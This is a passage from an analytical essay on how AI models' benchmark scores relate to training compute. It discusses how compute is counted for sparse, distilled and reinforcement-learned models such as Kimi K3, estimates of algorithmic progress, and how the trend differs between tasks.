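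The boundary describes what developers achieved with the methods they were using at the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training recipe can push scores above it at any level of compute, and they would expect the first sign to be more new models than expected scoring above the curve. Until several developers have released models trained that way, an outsider may see only one surprisingly high score, which is hard to distinguish from a score inflated by a leaked test.

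## Which computation the baseline counts

Pre-training is only part of the computation behind a model. Before pre-training, engineers run experiments, abandon some training runs and may use other models to write training text. Reinforcement learning comes afterward, and the finished model uses more computation each time it answers a question. A plot of capability against compute could include any of this on its horizontal axis, but most plots include little beyond pre-training.

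Leaving something out makes a model look more efficient. At the slope of 0.789 that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, multiplying a model's counted compute by k raises its expected log-odds by

0.789 × log10(k)

Doubling the compute adds 0.24, which raises an expected score from 50% to 56%. The actual score stays the same, so the residual falls by 0.24. The compute factor halves regardless of the slope.

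This assumes that the curve stays fixed. If every model used to fit the curve had also used twice its counted compute, the whole curve would shift sideways and the residuals would not change. The residuals are distorted when researchers count something for one model but not for the rest, or leave out something that took far more compute for one model than for the others.

### Active parameters and sparsity

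Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a good test case because the company published its design in detail but not its training compute. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The model card lists 93 layers, all but one of them with 896 experts. Each of these layers sends a token through 16 of the 896, plus two experts that process every token.

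Under the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter, each K3 training token took about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP. Moonshot has not disclosed the number of tokens, and it also withheld the chip-hours and the number and type of chips, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's previous large model, K2, had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the same number of tokens, or 1.9 × 10^25 with twice as many. That difference alone changes the residual by 0.24.

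Counting all 2.8 trillion parameters would be a much bigger mistake. It would multiply the compute estimate by 27 and raise an expected score of 50% to 76%.

The experts that a token skips require no arithmetic, but they still help the model. Different tokens go to different experts, so the model can store more than the parameters active for any one token could hold. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) reports that, at a fixed number of FLOP, Moonshot consistently got a lower loss on text kept out of training when it used more experts. K2 therefore has 384 experts, against 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and both models use eight per token. K3 uses an even smaller fraction, one in 56.

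A sparse model should therefore tend to beat a baseline built from ordinary models with the same FLOP. The saving in arithmetic is real, but a sparse model needs more memory and communication, which a FLOP count ignores. One copy of K3's parameters at 16 bits each takes up about 5.56 terabytes, which would fill roughly 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs several times more. The experts also sit on different chips, so each token's data must travel between them. K3 uses twice as many experts per token as K2, and Moonshot offset this by halving the data it sends to each one.

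The rule of 6 also leaves out attention, which could matter for a model that can read a million tokens at once. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the technical report, describes four stages of training on passages that grow from 8,000 to a million tokens. Moonshot limited the added computation by giving 69 of the 93 layers a form of attention whose computation per token does not grow with the length of the passage. It does grow in the other 24 layers, so the true total is somewhat above the rule's figure.

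In its launch post, Kimi says K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's, thanks to the new architecture and better training methods and data. K3 also does about 3.3 times as much arithmetic per training token. If both models trained on the same number of tokens, K3 should therefore perform like a K2 trained with about eight times the compute, even though its FLOP count would be only about 3.3 times K2's.

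### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, this way. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts that at 3.75% of the chip-hours for pre-training. Adding 3.75% to the counted compute raises the expected log-odds by 0.013, or about a third of a percentage point for a model in the middle of the scale.

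Reinforcement learning can raise capability by far more than the small amount of compute it adds would suggest. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although the two models had about the same loss. Adding reinforcement-learning FLOP to the total will therefore not explain the scores of reasoning models, at least while the amounts are small. But the amounts are growing quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3 and a similar one from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

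To find out how scores grow with this kind of compute, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured the share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after C chip-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited chip-hours. C_mid is the number of chip-hours at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table gives the fitted constants for four of the runs. The last two columns, calculated from the formula, show how much of the possible gain each run makes.

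| Run | A | C_mid (chip-hours) | B | Gain by 10,000 chip-hours | Gain by 100,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 93% | 99.9% |
| Same model, longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 44% | 98% |
| Same model, larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 46% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 80% | 99% |

The team continued the run with larger batches to 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely. The second half added only about 5% of the possible gain, according to the formula. A power law, the usual shape for pre-training loss, did badly on the same data and put the ceiling at 100% correct.

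Because of these ceilings, a FLOP of reinforcement learning can't be converted into FLOP of pre-training at a fixed rate. It improves performance a lot early in a run and almost not at all near the end. It also helps a stronger model more. Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the smaller model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. The training recipe also matters. In one set-up, computing the last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A baseline for reasoning models would need separate inputs for the two kinds of compute, and Khatri and colleagues leave such a law to future work.

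Reinforcement learning will usually make up a larger share of the total in chip-hours than in FLOP, because the chips that generate attempts do less arithmetic than the chips that update the model. In a typical run in this study, 64 of the 80 chips generated attempts and 16 updated the model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model was trained on every token it generated, each generating chip did only about a twelfth as much arithmetic as each updating chip.

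### Computation while answering

A reasoning model's score also depends on how much it may write before it answers. The first two rows of the table show two runs from the same starting model, one limited to about 14,000 tokens per answer and the other to 32,000. The higher limit slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%. Repeated runs differed by less than 2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. At the MMLU-Pro slope, which may not suit these problems, it is equivalent to using about 1.5 times the training compute. The limits applied during training as well as testing, so some of the gain may come from practice with longer answers.

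The same trained model, Kimi K3, scored 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 56.0% with them. That gain would look like a 4.3-fold increase in training compute if both scores were plotted against training compute using the slope of 0.789. Tools bring in outside information as well as extra computation, so the gain isn't all due to compute. K3 also has three thinking-effort settings, and every score on its model card comes from the highest.

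Adding the answering compute to the training total would not solve this. Writing a 100,000-token answer takes K3 about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, so a thousand such answers take about 2 × 10^19. That is about two millionths of the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP assumed above for pre-training, too little to change the expected score. It is better to compare models at the same token limit, or to draw a separate curve for each limit.

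### The teacher's compute

In distillation, a small student model learns from a teacher, and somebody had to pay for the teacher's training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out how much the teacher contributes. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. The teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token, and the student learned to match them. The student's loss followed this formula to within about 1%:

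L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

N_S is the student's parameter count, D_S is its number of training tokens, and L_T is the teacher's loss. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

The student's own FLOP depend only on its parameter count N_S and its training tokens D_S, but its loss also depends on the teacher's loss L_T, which the developer lowered by spending compute on the teacher. Two students with identical FLOP can therefore have quite different losses. A better teacher usually lowers the student's loss, but beyond a certain point the student can no longer imitate the teacher well, and a stronger teacher raises the student's loss.

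The study also gives a formula for the total compute. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter for running a model on one token, it becomes

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the cost of running and training the teacher to charge to the student. Take an invented student with 8 billion parameters that learns from 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion:

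| Compute counted | FLOP | Rise in expected log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.8 × 10^22 | – |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 0.47 |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1.68 |

The full count is 135 times the student's own. It is the right count for measuring how much compute the capability takes from scratch, but a developer that already has the teacher, or will use it for other things, can leave the teacher's compute out. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the budget has to cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives a better model than distillation. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives the better model, but only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size.

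Mertens and colleagues don't count a teacher model's compute as part of its student's training compute. They list teacher models among the possible ingredients of a company's "secret sauce", so any improvement a student gets from its teacher appears in their results as efficiency.

Many developers train a student on text that another model has written, without access to that model's probabilities. The formula for the student's loss does not cover this case, but the accounting problem is the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 can pass on much of its ability. Generating them would take R1 about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them would take 8 × 10^20. Training R1 itself took about 4 × 10^24, some 5,000 times as much as the student's extra training. A 32-billion-parameter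 student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 62.1% on GPQA, compared with 71.5% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%.

The essay estimates that, on GPQA, learning from R1 saved these students several times their pre-training compute. On a set of mathematics problems the saving was a hundredfold or more, which suggests that a single benchmark can greatly exaggerate the gain. The essay tentatively guesses that the saving from distillation is several-fold across a broad range of tasks.

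A developer can also generate training text with its own models, as Moonshot did on a large scale for K2. If the generating model is the same size as the model being trained, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. But developers discard a lot of generated text. If they keep one token in ten, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training on the kept tokens, and a count based on parameters and training tokens leaves out all the compute used for generation.

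K3 also had teachers, all trained by Moonshot. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. Moonshot has not said how much compute this took. If each of the nine had used the same share of its base model's pre-training compute as R1-Zero did, together they would have added 34% to K3's pre-training compute. At ten times that share, they would have used more than three times as much compute as pre-training.

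### Experiments and the whole stock of chips

Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments rather than on the final training runs of released models. The reinforcement-learning study by Khatri and colleagues was similar. Its longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, while the whole study took more than 400,000. Someone who copies the finished recipe needs only the compute for one run, which is at most a quarter of what it took to develop the recipe.

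Including experiments changes a residual only if developers differ in how much they experiment. Suppose one company's total compute is four times that of its final run and another's is twelve times. Counting total compute instead of final runs would then raise the second company's expected log-odds by 0.38 relative to the first's. A company that learns from its rivals' published methods can skip some experiments, so it will look more efficient when total compute is counted than when only final runs are.

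The widest count includes all the chips that a company or country has. This count gives a rate, in FLOP per second, so the total FLOP depends on how long the chips run and what they are used for. Many are used to serve customers. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it was short of compute.

Epoch AI uses total spending to compare companies' ability to compete. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The slope of 0.79 in log-odds is for a single model given ten times the training compute, so it doesn't predict how much higher Anthropic's models should score. A company can spread its budget over many models, experiments and users. Epoch AI also points out that the best American and Chinese models are not always the ones with the most training compute.

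### One model, three accounts

Suppose K3 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, each of its nine teachers took a tenth as much compute as pre-training, and Moonshot's experiments brought total compute to four times that of the training runs. Suppose also that a baseline with a slope of 0.789 gives an expected score of 50% for the pre-training compute alone, and that K3 scores 70%. Moonshot published K3's active parameter count and its nine-teacher training method, but the other numbers are invented.

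| Compute counted | FLOP | Expected score | Residual in log-odds | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.7 × 10^24 | 50% | 0.85 | 12 |
| Pre-training and the nine teachers | 1.8 × 10^25 | 55% | 0.63 | 6.2 |
| All of this and the experiments | 7.4 × 10^25 | 67% | 0.15 | 1.6 |

The same model, with the same score, looks 12 times as efficient as expected on one count of compute and 1.6 times as efficient on another. If the curve is based on pre-training compute, only the first row is a like-for-like comparison. The curve from Mertens and colleagues is based almost entirely on pre-training compute, because the fine-tuning tokens they included, where developers disclosed them, made little difference. Using the second or third row would require recounting compute in the same way for every other model behind the curve, and few developers publish enough information for that.

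Even the first row compares K3 fairly only with models that had similar help after pre-training.

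## How the baseline moves over time

A developer can usually get a higher score from a given amount of compute today than a year ago, because it has cleaner training text, a better architecture or better post-training. A baseline fitted to last year's models is therefore too low for this year's. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The name is a little misleading, since much of the fall comes from better data.

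In the simplest case, the whole curve moves to the left and keeps its shape. If new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 5, a developer with 10^22 FLOP can do what used to take 5 × 10^22, and one with 10^25 can do what used to take 5 × 10^25. The curve can also become steeper. Write C for capability and F for training compute, and suppose that capability used to follow C = k × ln F + b and now follows C = k′ × ln F + b′. To match a model trained with F today, the old methods would have needed more compute by a factor of

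e^((b′ − b)/k) × F^(k′/k − 1)

A single yearly rate can correct an old curve only if the slope has not changed. In that case, the second term is 1 and the factor is the same at every budget. If k′ is 10% larger than k, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the factor by 1.26, so the factor at 10^25 FLOP is 2.5 times the factor at 10^21 FLOP.

### Joining 38 benchmarks into one scale

To measure the drift, researchers need to compare models released years apart, and few benchmarks are useful for that long. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better of the two. Recent models nearly all do well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing every model's capability, C, and every benchmark's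 difficulty, D, on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number α, which differs between benchmarks, sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

The method can compare models that never took the same test if other models link the tests. Suppose an old model has a capability of 1 and took two tests, both with an α of 2. It scored 73% on the first, which puts that test's difficulty at 0.5, and 12% on the second, which puts its difficulty at 2. A newer model took only the second test and scored 50%, so its capability is 2. The formula implies that it would have scored 95% on the first test.

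Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. They chose the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and values of α that best fitted all the scores. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would not change the fit, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its α at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

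The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend in capability with either one comes from the benchmark scores. Some of that trend could still come from training models to do well on the benchmarks. One check compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading companies publicise with capabilities estimated from benchmarks that they don't. The publicised benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

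### Six times less compute a year

The next step relates capability to compute:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. Pooling models trained with different recipes makes k too high, so Ho and colleagues estimated it within model families that share a recipe. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 to capability.

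Subtracting k × ln F from a model's capability gives its b. Among models at the frontier of capability, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

In the same data, the best available capability rose by about 0.55 a year. If better methods accounted for 0.30 of that, larger compute budgets accounted for the other 0.25. At this value of k, a gain of 0.25 a year corresponds to using about 4.5 times as much compute each year.

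The range around the central estimate is wide, from 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because the three families give different values of k. Llama 3.1 has a much flatter slope than the other two, for reasons the team could not identify. They trusted that result least but had no good reason to drop it. They also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable, which gave a central estimate of 9 times a year.

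### What an old curve costs

Suppose someone judges a new model by a curve that was accurate 18 months earlier. The curve understates what the new model's compute can buy by a factor of

e^(1.5 × yearly rise in b / k)

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Capability missed after 18 months | Equivalent factor of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 7 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 12 |
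| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 150 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 0.45 | 14 |

An ordinary model would thus appear to be 7 to 150 times as efficient as expected. The top of that range is especially rough. The paper rounds the yearly gain for Llama 3.1 to a factor of 20, which compounds to about 90 over 18 months, not 150.

The capability that an old curve misses ranges only from 0.39 to 0.60, while the compute needed to make up the difference varies much more. Llama 3.1's slope is so flat that making up the difference with compute alone would take an enormous amount. Correcting an old curve therefore works fairly well for predicting a new model's capability, but the same correction expressed in compute is very uncertain.

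At the central estimate, a curve that is three months old is off by a factor of 1.6 in compute. After 18 months the factor is 14, which raises an expected MMLU-Pro score from 50% to 71% at the slope of 0.789. Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of similar size, 7.5 times, between their first and last periods. In competition mathematics, the upper boundary rose much further.

### Why the estimates disagree

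For a long time, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was about 3 times a year, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study of pre-training over that period that Ho also led. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho puts the margin of error after a data update at 1.5 to 64 times a year. He also accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the study wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which could have made the estimate much too high or too low.

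*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures from other people, a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3× from a study of AI prices. These add only limited support, because the first is a guess and the second concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

The estimate of k depends on the method, even when the data are much the same. As one alternative, Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models at once and got 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which frontier they followed. Both figures are probably too low because the pooled slope is too steep. Another alternative, a regression on both compute and date, gave 20 times a year, but compute and date are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

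The team also directly compared earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute. The estimated reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. These estimates are very sensitive to individual models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a yearly reduction of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

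Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress still differed by an order of magnitude in late 2026, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The paper uses this rate in a model of AI-driven research, and estimates varied more for it than for any other input.

### Gains that grow with the budget

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started from the LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, which nearly all current models use. They trained small models with and without the main improvements and measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts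 designs, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76.

That leaves a factor of almost 300 to explain, and most of it may depend on scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's curve was steeper, so its advantage grew with the compute budget. Removing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed the slope, which suggests that those improvements reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale.

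Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with early Transformers improves compute efficiency by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and tokens as Hoffmann's team recommended, rather than as Kaplan's did, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. This is an extreme extrapolation, across five powers of ten, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters.

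*Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for changes in slope and found them negligible. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Compute budgets rose steadily over the years that study covered, so its data could hardly distinguish the effect of a steeper curve from the effect of a later date.

The yearly rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with growing compute budgets. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. A curve fitted to models from 2024 already includes the gain from replacing LSTMs, so updating it with the historical rate would count that gain again.

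If progress helps large budgets more than small ones, a developer whose budget stays small benefits less from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. The paper also suggests another reading of Gundlach's result, that developers may have found methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. If so, they might have found different methods had compute stayed fixed.

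Other small experiments also give low rates. Gundlach's later *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6 times a year with the data and model size held fixed. The gains Patel and Han found from data and from model recipes between 2019 and 2025 come to about 1.9 times a year if the two multiply. Growth with scale is one possible reason studies of released models find faster progress. Another is that those models benefit from distillation, synthetic text and post-training, which small pre-training experiments mostly leave out.

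Ho thinks scale and data both matter, and doubts that either explains everything. Writing in February 2026, he points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. His best guess for the rate of progress, counting post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

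### Catching up and moving the frontier

A developer trying to match an existing model has advantages over one trying to build the best model yet. It knows the goal is attainable, can read what others have published, and may be able to train on the existing model's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI notes that distillation lowers the compute needed for capabilities that some model already has, but does not let a developer with the largest budget reach new ones.

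*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measures only the first kind of progress. MIRI took models from 2023 to 2025 and set a series of thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the decline in compute over time. The median rate of decline across the thresholds was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was a factor of 57.

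One threshold gave a rate of efficiency improvement of about 30,000 times a year. Grok 3 reached it first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute. The rate was so high because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its score, not because training had become ten times as efficient in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average rate to 44 times a year but left the median at 16.

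MIRI's analysis also compares two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a 40-fold drop per year in the compute needed for a given capability. Only the newer model reasons before it answers, but even the two base models were about equally capable. Both models were unusually efficient when they came out, so they may not be typical of other developers' models.

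Training efficiency may improve faster or slower at the frontier than it does for existing capabilities. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match an image-recognition model from 2012 had fallen 44-fold. It argues that this figure may greatly understate progress, because efficiency may improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. Reaching a new capability with much older methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but nobody ran those models, so researchers can only extrapolate.

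The two kinds of progress therefore need different baselines. It is fair to compare a model from a developer that is catching up with other recent models whose developers had access to the same published methods and teacher models. A record-setting model should instead be compared with the frontier trend, excluding distilled models. The last column of the table shows how much the rate of progress affects the result, using a hypothetical model that matches a year-old one with a tenth of the compute. Each value is that tenfold reduction in compute divided by the reduction expected after a year.

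| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute factor of the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small pre-training experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 4.8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 3.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, from 2023 | 6× | 1.7 |
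| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 1.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 0.6 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57× | 0.2 |

The model looks more than three times as efficient as expected at the familiar rate of 3× per year, but it is somewhat less efficient than expected at MIRI's median, which measures what this model did.

### Reasoning models and the break in 2024

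When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best capability over time, the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 a year before that and by 0.689 a year after, almost twice as fast. But in simulated data with a constant rate of progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change, a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, dated to October 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. However, April is about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September. The estimated date of a break can easily be off by some months, but part of the acceleration may have had another cause. After October 2024, every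 model that raised the frontier in Ho's data was a reasoning model.

Reasoning models broke the old trend because their gains came with little extra training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the improvement as comparable to the Transformer on some benchmarks. If it was equivalent to ten times the pre-training compute, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, it added 0.39 on Ho's scale, more than a year of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the 18 months after the break, the frontier rose about 0.5 more than it would have on the earlier trend. An improvement of 0.39 spreading through the industry could explain about three quarters of that difference.

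Projections of the drift depend on what is causing it. The effect of a one-off improvement fades once every developer has adopted it, whereas continued growth in reinforcement learning could keep moving the curve. Evidence from open models suggests that post-training has kept contributing. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the open frontier, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of closed models.

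### Unpublished methods

Most models whose training compute is known come from developers that also publish their methods, so a curve fitted to them may lag behind what the leading laboratories can do with unpublished methods. Secrecy has commercial value. Pachocki acknowledged, when publishing OpenAI's loss figures, that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

One old example suggests how large the gap between private and public methods can be. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models with two open families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher matched their HellaSwag scores with about a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had divided that compute poorly between parameters and tokens. DeepMind's private training text is a plausible reason. The comparison uses only one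 benchmark, and the open families were research projects that weren't aiming for the highest possible score, so the gap between the best private and best public methods was probably less than tenfold.

At Ho's central rate, methods six months ahead of the public ones would have the same effect as 2.4 times as much compute, and methods a year ahead would have the same effect as 6 times as much. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how far ahead their methods are, or whether the lead is the same for pre-training and post-training.

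## How the baseline differs between tasks

A model can do much better than its training compute would suggest on one benchmark and no better than average on another. In Epoch AI's plots, each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP goes with about 12 more percentage points on GPQA Diamond. On MATH Level 5, it goes with about 17 more points, and the models are scattered much more widely around the trend. Guessing accounts for most of the difference in slope, since correcting the GPQA scores for it turns 12 points into 16, but it doesn't account for the difference in scatter.

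Epoch AI's tables list ten models that have a compute estimate and a score on both benchmarks. The table below compares four of them with straight lines fitted to all ten. These lines rise 7 and 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. They are flatter than Epoch AI's because the sample is small and includes models below 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond, actual (expected) | MATH Level 5, actual (expected) |
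|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% (31%) | 8% (18%) |
| Qwen2 72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 38% (36%) | 43% (24%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% (39%) | 22% (29%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% (44%) | 45% (36%) |

Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B are both close to the line on GPQA, but on MATH Level 5 Qwen2 is 19 points above it and Llama 3 is 7 points below. The two models tie on GPQA, and Llama 3 used 2.6 times as much compute, so Qwen2 looks 2.6 times as efficient on that benchmark. On MATH Level 5, Llama 3 would need to gain 21 points to match Qwen2, which at Epoch AI's slope would take 17 times as much compute as it used. Combined with the 2.6-fold difference in compute, this makes Qwen2 look about 45 times as efficient.

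GPT-4's results were similarly mixed. A 2023 forum analysis fitted S-curves to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, then compared GPT-4 with those curves on the four benchmarks for which OpenAI had published comparable scores. GPT-4 did better than expected on ARC, as expected on HellaSwag, and worse than expected on WinoGrande and on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. On average it was on trend. Some of this is noise, since GPT-4's compute was a guess and the benchmarks were nearly saturated, but the ARC score alone would have made the model look unusually efficient.

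### Facts take up parameters

Two models trained with equal compute can differ a lot in size. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues tested whether the best split between parameters and tokens depends on the skill. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and measured the loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of factual questions and coding tasks. At a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger than the best model for predicting general text, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more tokens.

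The training text could have caused this difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. So the team varied both shares widely at the smallest compute budget. Adding more text relevant to a skill raised the best model size for that skill, but when the shares were equal, the best model for factual questions still had more parameters than the best model for code. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress. A model can apply one rule to many programs, but it can't work out one person's birthplace from another's.

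A small model trained on a lot of text should therefore fall further below the curve on a trivia test than on a coding test. This fits the results of 13-billion-parameter models, which have come close to full marks in competition mathematics but have reached only about 50% on MMLU-Pro. A mixture-of-experts model might show the opposite pattern if its inactive parameters store facts.

The evidence for reasoning is weaker than the evidence for facts. Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in because reasoning is hard to define, and they varied the training text only at 6 × 10^18 FLOP. *Sloth* appears to contradict them, since it found that reasoning scores depended mostly on the number of parameters. But Roberts and colleagues measured the loss on code in small experimental models, while *Sloth* used the benchmark scores of released models. Model size probably matters for facts beyond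 its effect on compute, but whether it matters less for reasoning is unsettled.

### What the developer worked on

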